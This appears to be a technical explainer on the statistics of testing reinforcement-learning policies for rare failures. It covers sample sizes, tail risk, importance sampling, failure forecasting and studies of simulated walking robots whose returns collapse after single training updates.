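To have at most a 5% chance of missing a failure that occurs with probability $p$ per episode, a test needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ episodes, which is close to $3/p$ when $p$ is small. A 1% failure requires 299 episodes and a 0.1% failure requires 2,995. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the requirement as at least $1/p$ episodes, but a test of exactly that length still misses the failure 37% of the time. A test of $2/p$ episodes misses it 13.5% of the time, though an appendix to the paper mistakenly puts the 13.5% figure above 50%. The paper gives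 the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Random testing would have to cover at least that distance before the company could be reasonably confident that the car was worth deploying.

The episode counts above are for seeing at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate takes far more episodes, because the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Estimating a 0.1% failure rate with 10% relative error takes about 100,000 episodes. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event with 1% relative error takes 10 billion simulations.

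### What a test without failures establishes

The same equation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when $n$ episodes contained no failure. The bound is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, because any higher rate would produce no failures in $n$ episodes less than 5% of the time. It is about $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. A test of 30 episodes with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The upper bound is 1.2% for 256 episodes and 0.3% for 1,000.

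The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A policy that never fails still gets a bound of 10% from a 30-episode test because the test is so short. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a version of this problem in medicine, where regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that the trials did not observe, and the assigned frequency can be higher than the true one. For the same reason, bounds from tests of different lengths are not a sound basis for ranking two policies.

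When a test does contain failures, a more general calculation takes over. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use it to decide whether a customer should accept a policy whose internal workings the supplier keeps secret. If $k$ of the $n$ episodes failed, the upper bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. With $k=0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the equation reduces to the one behind the rule of three. One failure in 100 episodes gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the failure rate, well above the observed 1%. The usual margin of error, based on a bell curve, is unsafe here because a test with no failures gives an estimated failure rate of zero with a margin of zero, however short the test was.

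GS and colleagues accept a policy only if the bound is below a limit chosen in advance. With a limit of 5% and a confidence of 90%, a policy needs 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 if it fails once. They count an episode as a failure if the policy breaches a safety limit or does not achieve its goal. Otherwise, a policy could pass by ending every episode immediately, before it breached a safety limit.

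Both bounds require independent episodes, drawn from the conditions to which the claim applies. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which compares ways for a robot policy to encode its actions, instead tests each task from a fixed set of 50 starting states, following a common benchmark. Running a deterministic policy through such a set ten times in a deterministic simulator would produce 500 episodes but only 50 distinct ones, so the bound would still be 6%.

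### A tail average based on one episode

CVaR needs more data than a failure count because it uses only the worst episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, the worst 1% is a single episode, so the estimated 1% CVaR is the lowest score.

The policy that scores 100 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the other 1% has a true 1% CVaR of 0. A 100-episode test has a 37% chance of containing no failure, in which case the estimate is 100. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The estimate therefore varies widely between tests and is too high on average, at about 37. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) also attributes the volatility of the usual estimate to the scarcity of extreme observations. Even with Bates and colleagues' 1,000 episodes, only ten fall in the worst 1%.

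### When the mean falls where few scores do

If researchers publish only an average, readers can miss even a common kind of bad episode. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds per algorithm and game. They then had each of the 150 resulting policies play its game 100 times and plotted the scores.

On the game Q\*bert, policies trained with the algorithm A2C had a mean score of 2,425. The scores formed two clusters with the mean between them, and scores near the mean were among the rarest. The standard error was only 54 points, so the experiment estimated the mean precisely even though a typical game did not score near it. Playing more games would have reduced the standard error without making scores near the mean more common. The other two algorithms did not produce two clusters on Q\*bert, so the game alone probably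 did not cause them.

Scores on Space Invaders also formed two clusters, but only when Clary and colleagues pooled all ten policies, whereas on Q\*bert single policies produced both clusters. The two imaginary laboratories described earlier differed in the same way. A separate histogram for each policy reveals the difference, and playing 100 more games to make one takes far less computation than training another policy.

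### Why the winner looks better than it is

Researchers often train several policies and keep the best. Clary and colleagues report that most choose the policy with the highest mean score, and some choose the one with the highest single score.

The highest single score is a poor way to compare policies because it favors variable ones. Suppose one policy always scores 90, and another scores 60 in 90% of episodes and 120 in the other 10%. The second policy has a mean of only 66, but in a test of ten episodes it has a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) of scoring 120 at least once and so having the highest score. Running more episodes makes this more likely, and with 100 episodes it is almost certain.

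Choosing by the mean is better, but it has a weaker form of the same bias. Suppose a laboratory trains ten identical copies of policy A and tests each for ten episodes. Each copy has a 20% chance of avoiding failure in all ten, so the chance that at least one does is 89%. The highest average is therefore usually a perfect 100, although the expected return is 85. Ten copies of the steadier policy B, tested in the same way, would have a best average of about 88. If the laboratory chose the policy with the highest average from all twenty, it would almost always choose a copy of A, even though all twenty have the same expected return.

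The laboratory can remove this bias by testing the winner again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new scores. The luck that helped the winner does not carry over, so the expected average on the new episodes is 85. Thirty fresh episodes would also have a more than 99% chance of including at least one burned breakfast. But if the laboratory retests several finalists and picks the best new score, the bias returns, and the new winner needs another test. Clary and colleagues also suggest corrections such as cross-validation, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another.

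### Searching for starting conditions that cause failure

Most random tests will miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 episodes. But if failures depend on how an episode begins, an evaluator can search for starting conditions likely to cause them. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tried this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which had to stand without falling. They searched over track shapes for the car and initial poses for the humanoid.

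Their method trains a second neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. This is difficult because a good policy rarely fails. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of fewer than 300,000. So they also used records from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker and fell more often. The predictor received the stage of training and the amount of random exploration as inputs, so it could learn which poses were difficult from the failures of weaker policies.

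The evaluator then draws a large batch of starting conditions at random (1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid), picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the policy from it. If the policy succeeds, the evaluator repeats this with a new batch. Running the predictor takes much less computation than running the simulator, so screening thousands of starting conditions adds little computation.

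For the typical humanoid policy, the search found a fall after 33 episodes on average, against 110,000 for random testing. That cut the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For the car, the search took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. A simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, also beat random testing for most of the five humanoid policies, typically finding a fall after about 10,000 episodes. But it never found a fall for one of them, because that policy had learned to handle all of those poses while still failing from others. The simpler method didn't help for the car, because fewer than 20 of the training tracks could occur in the test and none of those caused a crash.

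The method assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to the failures of its earlier, weaker versions. If training removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor would direct the search to the wrong starts. The method also cannot help when failures come entirely from random events later in the episode, since every start is then equally risky.

A successful search also gives little information about how often failures occur. When started from poses chosen to be difficult, the humanoid fell about once in 33 episodes, thousands of times its true failure rate. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that searches can also concentrate on one kind of failure and miss the rest.

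### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* recovers the true rate from a test that deliberately contains too many difficult cases. The evaluator draws starting conditions from a new distribution $q$ in which dangerous ones are common, and then gives each failure a weight equal to how likely its start is in ordinary use divided by how likely it was in the test. If $C_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, and $d(x)$ is the ordinary probability of starting condition $x$, the estimate is

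$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i.$$

Suppose a robot starts on ice once in 1,000 episodes, falls in half of those, and never falls elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, and a random test of 200 episodes would contain no falls about 90% of the time. If the evaluator instead starts half of the 200 episodes on ice, about 50 of them end in a fall, and each fall has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. The estimate is $50 \times 0.002/200 = 0.0005$, or 0.05%, which matches the true rate.

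The estimate can be badly wrong if the evaluator did not anticipate a kind of failure. Suppose that the robot also starts on gravel once in 1,000 episodes and falls in half of those, but only one test episode in 100,000 starts on gravel. The true failure rate is now 0.1%. Nearly every 200-episode test will contain no gravel and give an estimate of 0.05%, and the results will show no sign of an error. If a fall on gravel occurs, its weight is 100, and that one episode adds 50 percentage points to the estimate. The formula is correct on average, but only because rare, enormous overestimates balance many underestimates. If the test never included gravel, the estimate would be too low even on average.

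Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose how often to test each start. They proved that testing is most efficient when each start's usual probability is scaled in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 under random testing. For the car, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. They had needed only 33 episodes to find one humanoid fall, so the savings are much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a single failure.

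They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. The policy selected using importance sampling was more than three times as robust as the one selected by random testing. The last version was not always the most reliable.

To check their estimates, the researchers ran 20 million random episodes on the humanoid, more than a user who needed the shortcut could run. They acknowledge that if the predictor gives some starting states too low a failure probability, a limited test will often report too low a failure rate. To guard against this, they suggest also running random tests and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but a failure the predictor misses will still go undetected if it is too rare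 to appear in the random tests.

Importance sampling becomes harder when the dangerous randomness occurs throughout an episode, such as gusts of wind at every step. The weight of an episode is then a product with one factor per step. If each of 1,000 factors is only 1% too large, the product is too large by a factor of about 21,000. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods do not scale to long episodes with many possible states. Their method adjusts the sampling according to the current state, and it was more accurate than the methods they compared it with on four simulated systems. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance sampling methods also need many examples of failure to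 learn where to sample, which is circular when failures are rare. Uesato's team avoided this problem only by using failures from weaker policies.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad episodes

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. It offers a way to estimate outcomes worse than any in the test. The usual method, *peaks over threshold*, works with losses, such as the number of points by which the walking robot falls short of a full 4,000-point walk. The evaluator first picks a threshold $u$ that is bad but not extremely rare, and collects the episodes whose loss $X$ exceeds it. A theorem shows that for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which they exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

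$$\Pr(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ determines the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. The evaluator fits both to the collected episodes and then calculates the CVaR at a more extreme level. If a fraction $f$ of episodes exceeds the threshold, the average loss over the worst fraction $a$, where $a$ is smaller than $f$, is

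$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{(f/a)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right).$$

Suppose 100 of the walker's 1,000 episodes lose more than 1,000 points, and the evaluator wants the average loss over the worst 0.1%. The ordinary estimate would use only the worst episode, while the fitted curve uses all 100. If $\sigma = 200$ and $\xi$ is close to 0, the curve gives an average loss of about 2,120 points.

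With $\xi = 0.2$ it would be 3,140. A sample of 100 episodes can barely distinguish the two values of $\xi$, so the extrapolation replaces the noise of one extreme observation with uncertainty about $\xi$. At the 0.01% level, the curve with $\xi = 0.2$ predicts an average loss of nearly 5,000 points, although a robot that falls immediately loses only about 4,000.

A high threshold leaves few episodes and makes the fit erratic, but if the threshold is too low, the theorem's approximation fails and the estimate is biased. Troop and colleagues derived a correction for that bias, which allows a lower threshold and therefore more data. Their theory covers heavy-tailed losses, which have no upper limit and become rarer relatively slowly as they get larger. Financial losses are often heavy-tailed, but losses in a task with a minimum possible return are not.

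Extreme value methods also assume that the worst episodes continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. For example, a robot's small losses may come from walking slowly and its large ones from falling. If the recorded episodes include no falls, the fitted curve describes only the losses from slow walking, and a more careful choice of threshold won't fix this.

### Forecasting the worst case among many tasks

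In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a related method to forecast how likely a language model was to give harmful instructions in response to the most dangerous of tens of thousands of requests, after testing it on at most 1,000. They measured the model's probability of failing on each test request, rather than only whether it failed. They converted these probabilities to a scale on which the upper tail should be roughly straight, fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Because the line was fitted to only ten points, the forecasts depended noticeably on which requests were in the test.

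This forecast also fails if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the test lacked. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) proposes changing the agent instead of the forecasting method. If an agent's behaviour on common tasks predicts little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common tasks can work. But an engineer can train the agent so that its behaviour on common tasks does predict its behaviour on rare ones.

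The idea was tested in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps. Each layout is a separate task, and its risk score is the agent's *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on that layout and the agent's expected return. About 0.15% of layouts have many traps, so a test set of 96 usually contains none of them, while a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three.

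Training repeats a simulated version of the forecast. The algorithm randomly splits a large collection of layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, fits a line to the ten highest regrets in the test set, and compares it with the highest regrets in the deployment set. It then changes the policy's parameters to reduce the squared error. An agent could make its failures predictable by failing more, so the algorithm uses a layout's contribution only when it would lower that layout's regret. A similar experiment, in which a language model had to keep a password secret, omitted this precaution. The forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

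On new layouts, training with the forecasting objective reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for higher return reduced it by a factor of 15, so the forecasting objective had no advantage on its own. When Schwarzer and Niekum also applied a simple correction to the forecasts, fitted on the training layouts, the factors were 52 with the forecasting objective and 26 with ordinary training. Training with the forecasting objective also raised the mean return by 27%, compared with 18% for ordinary training, and reduced the worst regret to less than a third of its original value.

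Those results used exact regrets, which a computer can calculate for a small grid but not for a walking robot. In another experiment, the agent learned from the average return of a few sampled episodes per layout. With 16 episodes, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 30, compared with 10 for ordinary training, but the advantage is uncertain because the factor of 30 had a standard error of 14. With one episode per layout, the forecast still improved, but the agent's mean return fell from 0.76 to 0.16. Many of the corrected forecasts in this experiment were also almost constant, so they could be accurate on average while hardly distinguishing a dangerous set of layouts from a safer one.

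The forecast is for the worst layout, not the worst episode on a given layout. Regret is based on an average over episodes, so an agent that failed once in 1,000 attempts on every layout would have low regret everywhere, and the forecast would not reveal these failures.

The training also needs risk scores for many tasks, including some of the rare ones, so it still requires a large test. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful to people who must make many later forecasts from small tests. Their main task collections were artificial, and the new tasks were always of the same kinds as those in training. They also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, and recommend checking the trained agent with measurements not used in training.

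## Equal averages, different falls: walking robots under small parameter changes

Rahn and colleagues changed the policies of simulated walking robots by a single training step while holding the episode's conditions fixed. Most tests for rare failures do the reverse, holding the policy fixed and varying the episode. The single step often turned a successful run into a fall, and policies with nearly the same average return differed greatly in how often this happened.

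### One random update, repeated 1,000 times

In each repetition of the experiment, the researchers apply one update, based on a new random batch of data, to the same saved policy. They then run the altered policy for up to 1,000 steps from a fixed starting posture. If $R(\theta)$ is the return that a policy with parameters $\theta$ earns from that posture, $u$ is the update rule and $X$ is the random batch, each repetition measures

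$$R\big(u(\theta, X)\big).$$

One thousand repetitions give an estimate of the post-update return distribution.

TD3 and SAC store past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from batches of 256 stored steps, so each repetition draws a different batch from the buffer. PPO learns from new experience, so each repetition uses a batch that a randomly perturbed copy of the policy has just collected.

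For each robot, Rahn and colleagues trained each of the three algorithms 20 times and saved ten policies from each run, for a total of 600 policies. At 1,000 updates per policy, that makes 600,000 episodes. They mapped the Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and one-legged Hopper robots this way.

The simulated physics and the policies are both deterministic during these tests, so all the spread in the experiment comes from the parameter changes. The results therefore don't directly show how much an unaltered policy's returns vary between episodes.

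A single update changes each parameter only slightly, by at most about 0.0003, the learning rate used for TD3 and SAC. Yet many policies had a left-tail probability well above zero, and for some of them about 10% of updates cut the return to less than half of its most common value. At any given average return, the policies ranged from very steady to very erratic.

Each point on a training curve shows the score of a saved policy, which was produced by an update on a random batch. If 10% of such updates lead to a collapse, about one saved policy in ten will look like a failure because of its last batch. The others will look sound, even though one more update could cause the same collapse. Rahn and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of returns around a policy represents its quality better than its own score.

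The long tails do not depend on the chosen starting posture, since they also appeared in three TD3 runs when the Ant and the walker started from other states recorded during training. The researchers found similarly varied distributions on simulated quadrupeds and humanoids from a different set of tasks. On four Atari games, single updates to PPO policies also changed the scores considerably, but the distributions had different shapes, which the left-tail probability described less well.

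### Two gaits with one average

Rahn and colleagues recorded videos of pairs of policies whose post-update returns had similar averages but different spreads. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each pair.

| Robot (algorithm) | Steadier policy | Riskier policy |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (TD3) | 5,152 ± 442 | 5,142 ± 2,042 |
| Hopper (SAC) | 1,713 ± 117 | 1,721 ± 820 |
| Walker2D (TD3) | 2,241 ± 94 | 2,229 ± 922 |
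| Ant (SAC) | 2,548 ± 536 | 2,609 ± 1,659 |

The main danger for HalfCheetah is flipping onto its back and getting stuck there. The steadier policy keeps the body close to the ground, where it cannot easily flip. The riskier one often tips up into the air and eventually flips. On Hopper, the steadier policy hops upright and balanced, while the riskier one curves its body, which is sometimes faster but ends with it tripping. The riskier walker leans backwards, possibly to take longer steps, and falls near the end of its run. The riskier Ant runs too fast to avoid flipping over.

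Since the averages are equal, the riskier gaits must earn more when they succeed. Suppose the riskier HalfCheetah policy has only two outcomes and a failed run earns nothing. For the mean to be 5,142 and the standard deviation 2,042, about 14% of updates would have to cause a failure and the rest would have to earn about 5,950, which is about 800 points more than the steadier policy's average. If failed runs keep the points they earned before the failure, the failure rate must be higher. Policy A, the unreliable breakfast cook, has the same pattern, except that here the parameter change determines which outcome occurs.

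Rahn and colleagues chose these pairs for contrast, so the pairs show that policies with equal averages can differ in this way, but not how often they do. The maps of 600 policies are better evidence of how often this happens, and they contain many policies with similar means and very different tails.

### How a run fails

A low return could come from a gait that is slightly worse at every step, or from a good gait that suddenly breaks down. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues selected ten TD3 policies per robot with a left-tail probability above zero. For each policy, they compared a successful run with a failing run that followed a different update. The successful run earned within 10% of the average post-update return, and the failing run earned less than half of the most common post-update return.

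They then plotted the failing run's accumulated reward against its partner's for each pair. Nearly all the curves began on the diagonal, with both runs earning reward at almost exactly the same rate, and abruptly turned horizontal when the failing run made a misstep. If the failing policy were worse throughout, the curve would rise at a shallow angle from the beginning.

On Walker2D, the misstep is a fall, which ends the episode. On HalfCheetah, the episode continues after the robot flips. While it stays flipped, the robot earns little or nothing, and in some runs it loses points. Sometimes it recovers and earns reward at the old rate, but it doesn't regain the points it missed.

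A sudden failure affects the return distribution differently from a general decline. Suppose a walker earns 4 points a step, or 4,000 in a full episode, and 5% of updates make it fall at a uniformly random step. Then 95% of the returns are 4,000 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 4,000, which gives a mean of 3,900 and a standard deviation of about 507. If every update instead reduced the reward per step by 2.5%, every return would be 3,900, so the mean would be the same but the distribution would have no tail.

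In the first case, 5% of updates cause a fall, but the left-tail probability is 2.5% because half of the falls happen after step 500, when the robot has already earned at least half of its usual return. Someone who wants to count falls should therefore record them directly.

The paired runs cannot show how common sudden failures are compared with mild declines, because the researchers selected runs with severe losses. But the selection did not depend on how those losses occurred. A policy that earned 40% of the usual reward at every step would also have counted as a failure, and the plots contain almost no such runs.

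### Straight lines between policies

If a steady policy and an erratic one can earn the same average return, it is natural to ask whether training could move from one to the other without passing through bad policies. Rahn and colleagues tested this by mixing the parameters of two TD3 policies in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

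At $\alpha = 0$ the mixture is the second policy, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the first, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every parameter is the average of its values in the two policies. Each policy contains tens of thousands of parameters that work together, so there is no obvious reason to expect a robot controlled by the averaged policy to walk at all.

When both policies came from the same training run, the mixtures usually walked about as well as the originals. The returns became less erratic as the mixture approached the steadier policy and did not collapse along the way, even when more than 100,000 training steps separated the two policies. When the policies came from different runs, the line between them usually crossed a region of very low returns.

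For a larger comparison, the researchers took 500 pairs of each kind per robot and tested 100 mixtures of each pair. They added a little random noise to each mixture's parameters and counted a collapse when the return fell below 10% of the lower of the two original returns. Mixtures of policies from the same run collapsed far less often. A smaller experiment on the four Atari games gave the same result.

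Rahn and colleagues suggest that each training run specialises in one family of behaviours. If so, the steady and erratic policies within a run are variants of one gait, and an engineer could reach the steadier variant without teaching the robot to walk again. The failures between runs are harder to interpret, because reordering a neural network's hidden units changes its list of parameters but not its behaviour. Two runs could learn the same gait with their units in a different order, and averaging their parameters might still produce a policy that fails. A collapse on the straight line between two policies therefore doesn't prove that their gaits are different, or that no curved path connects them.

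### Rejecting updates that worsen the tail

Mixing policies only works if the engineer already has a steadier one from the same run. Rahn and colleagues also wanted a way to find one from an erratic policy alone. Their procedure continues ordinary TD3 training but checks each update before keeping it:

1. Sample many random updates of the current policy, run each result, and calculate the CVaR of the returns (the average of the worst fraction).
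2. Propose one update, and estimate the CVaR around the proposed policy in the same way.
3. Keep the update if the new CVaR is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the old one, where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Otherwise, restore the networks and the replay buffer to their previous state.

The goal was to reduce the left-tail probability, but the procedure doesn't use it to choose updates. A policy that always performs terribly has a left-tail probability of zero, because its return never falls far below its usual level. CVaR avoids this problem because it depends on the returns of the worst runs. The researchers tried several cutoffs for the worst runs and found that 10% gave the best balance between average return and robustness.

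They applied the procedure to at least ten starting policies per robot, with five repetitions each. After 40 training steps, the procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 did from the same starting policies. There were therefore steadier policies near the starting ones, and some of TD3's updates led towards them, but ordinary TD3 also accepted updates that led elsewhere.

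The drawback is the number of simulations needed to judge each update. With 1,000 samples, as in the mapping experiment, and 1,000 steps per run, one CVaR estimate takes a million simulated steps, as many as the entire original TD3 training run. Estimating the CVaR before and after each of 40 proposals would take 80 million steps, or about half that if the experimenter reuses the estimate for the current policy. Using fewer samples would reduce the number of steps, but a 10% CVaR from 100 samples depends on only ten runs, so more of the judgments would be due to chance.

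The tolerance also lets losses accumulate, because the procedure compares each proposal only with the current policy. With $\delta$ at 1%, each of 40 accepted updates could lower the CVaR by 1%, for a total loss of about a third ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). An engineer could prevent this by also comparing every proposal with the original policy.

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for a similar idea, in the setting of agents built on language models. Its theorem concerns policies that seldom do much worse than their own average when disturbed: the chance of a shortfall greater than $\epsilon$ is no more than $\bar\beta$. Repeated updates can lead to such a policy if each one has a small enough chance $\beta$ of making things worse. The permitted chance is tiny:

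$$\beta \le \frac{\epsilon^2\bar\beta}{100\,C^2 + \epsilon^2\bar\beta},$$

where $C$ is the range of possible returns. For a drop of a tenth of that range with a probability of 5%, $\beta$ must be below about 5 in a million. Confirming so low a rate by random testing would take some 600,000 runs without a failure for every update. The theorem also assumes that the starting policy's returns already vary little, apart from a negligible set of cases, and that the return changes continuously with the policy. Rahn and colleagues attribute the falls to abrupt jumps in the return as the parameters change, so the second assumption fits their robots poorly.

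### Using the critic instead of extra simulations

In *Moments Matter*, a workshop paper posted in January 2026, Jabs and colleagues looked for a way to narrow the post-update distribution with less computation. They changed the *critic*, the part of a learning algorithm that predicts future return. PPO uses the critic to calculate an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic had predicted for that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

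An ordinary critic predicts a single number. Jabs and colleagues replaced it with a *distributional critic*, which uses 51 quantiles to predict a whole distribution of returns, and subtracted a penalty from each advantage. One variant penalised the predicted distribution's kurtosis (the heaviness of its tails), and another penalised its skewness (the direction of the longer tail):

$$\hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w_{\text{kurt}}\,\mathrm{Kurt}(Z(s_t)), \qquad \hat A_t \leftarrow \hat A_t - w_{\text{skew}}\,\mathrm{Skew}(Z(s_t)).$$

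Here $\hat A_t$ is the advantage at step $t$, $Z(s_t)$ is the predicted distribution in state $s_t$, and the weights $w$ are zero or positive. The critic learns from the ordinary randomness of training episodes, so the method doesn't need to simulate alternative updates. It assumes that avoiding states with unusual return distributions will also keep the policy away from parameters where a small change causes a fall.

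The researchers trained each method ten times on each of the four robots and measured the standard deviation of the post-update returns. They also ran their own implementation of Rahn and colleagues' rejection procedure.

| Robot | PPO | Update rejection | Distributional critic, no penalty | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
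| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

With the kurtosis penalty, the spread fell by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper and by 27% on Ant, but rose by 56% on HalfCheetah. On Walker2D, the distributional critic without a penalty did much worse than PPO, so the improvement did not come from predicting a distribution alone. Jabs and colleagues report that average returns stayed similar. Since a standard deviation also counts unusually good runs, these figures don't show how much of the change was in the lower tail, which the rejection procedure targets.

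#### Why HalfCheetah got worse

Jabs and colleagues propose that PPO is erratic when its critic's values do not track the returns that follow an update. They sampled 10,000 updates per robot and compared the critic's values with the returns. The correlation was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, about 0.5 on the Ant and Hopper, and 0.20 on Walker2D. PPO's critic was most accurate on HalfCheetah, the one robot where the penalties did not help.

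With four robots, this evidence is suggestive at best. Ant and Hopper had almost identical correlations (0.49 and 0.50), but the kurtosis penalty reduced the spread nearly three times as much on Hopper. The measurement also differs from the hypothesis. The paper defines good tracking as a correlation between two variances across many policies, meaning that the critic's values should become more variable when returns do. The reported correlations are instead between individual values and individual returns around the final policies.

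#### A sign problem and a cancellation

The printed skewness formula has the wrong sign for avoiding failures because it subtracts weighted skewness from the advantage. A distribution with a long lower tail has negative skewness, so subtracting it raises the advantage. Policy A's returns have a skewness of −1.96, so with a weight of 0.1 the formula would add 0.196 to the advantage. It would reward policy A's mix of high scores and severe failures, and penalise policy C, whose unusual returns are all high.

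The surrounding text describes a penalty on asymmetry in either direction, which would require the absolute value of the skewness. The code may have used the absolute value, but the paper doesn't link to the code, and Jabs and colleagues had not posted a revised version of the paper by the end of January 2026. The skewness variant narrowed the spread on Walker2D and Hopper, which would be surprising if it had been rewarding lower tails. The sign doesn't affect the main Walker2D result, a drop from 799 to 196, because that result comes from the kurtosis variant, and kurtosis is never negative.

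A less obvious difficulty affects both variants. As printed, the penalty depends on the state but not on the action. It therefore lowers the advantage of every action in that state by the same amount and gives the policy no reason to prefer one over another. In the standard policy-gradient calculation, any term $b(s)$ that depends only on the state cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \int \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,da = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

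The cancellation is only approximate in PPO, because PPO limits how far an update can change the policy and learns from finite batches. Elsewhere, the paper writes the critic as a function of both state and action, and a penalty that depends on both would not cancel. It is unclear from the printed formula why the method works, even where the measured improvement is large.

### Does sensitivity to parameters predict fragility in use?

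A deployed robot's policy usually has fixed parameters, but the robot faces worn motors, uneven floors and loads that the simulator did not include. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy that tolerates parameter changes may also cope better with such disturbances, and that erratic neighbourhoods may contribute to failures when engineers transfer a policy from simulation to a real robot. They did not test either suggestion.

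The idea is plausible because the parameters affect the robot only through its actions. A small parameter change $\epsilon$ alters the action in state $s$ by approximately $J(s)\,\epsilon$, where the *Jacobian* matrix $J(s)$ contains the sensitivity of each action to each parameter. If a slight change in torques makes the robot fall, a slight motor error may well do the same.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to turn this intuition into a theorem. They consider a policy whose expected return stays the same for every parameter change up to size $E$, and conclude that it also stays the same for action disturbances up to a size $\Delta$, where

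$$\Delta \le \|J\|\,E + O(E^2).$$

But this inequality is an upper bound on the tolerated disturbance, so it holds even if $\Delta$ is zero. A guarantee would need a lower bound. The difference matters if some actions barely respond to the parameters. For example, if small parameter changes have little effect on the ankle torque in one posture, the return could be insensitive to those changes even though a small error in the ankle motor would topple the robot.

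*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with more explicit assumptions. One is that the Jacobian has full row rank, which means that every small change of action in a given state can be produced by some parameter change. This excludes an ankle that doesn't respond to parameter changes at all. The restated result still gives an upper bound. A single parameter change also differs from gusts of wind, because it shifts the actions at every step in a related way, while gusts push in a new direction at each step.

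#### Flatter training, tougher robots

The experiments in the same paper are more persuasive than its theorem. Lee and Yoon combined PPO with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also perform well. At each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces performance most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This adds one gradient calculation per update, which takes far less computation than the thousands of episodes needed for update rejection.

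They trained both versions five times per robot without disturbances. Then they tested the frozen policies with random noise in the actions or a torso 20% heavier than normal, averaging over 100 runs. Each cell gives the average return without and with the disturbance.

| Robot and disturbance | PPO | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, noisy actions | 4,758 → 1,469 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
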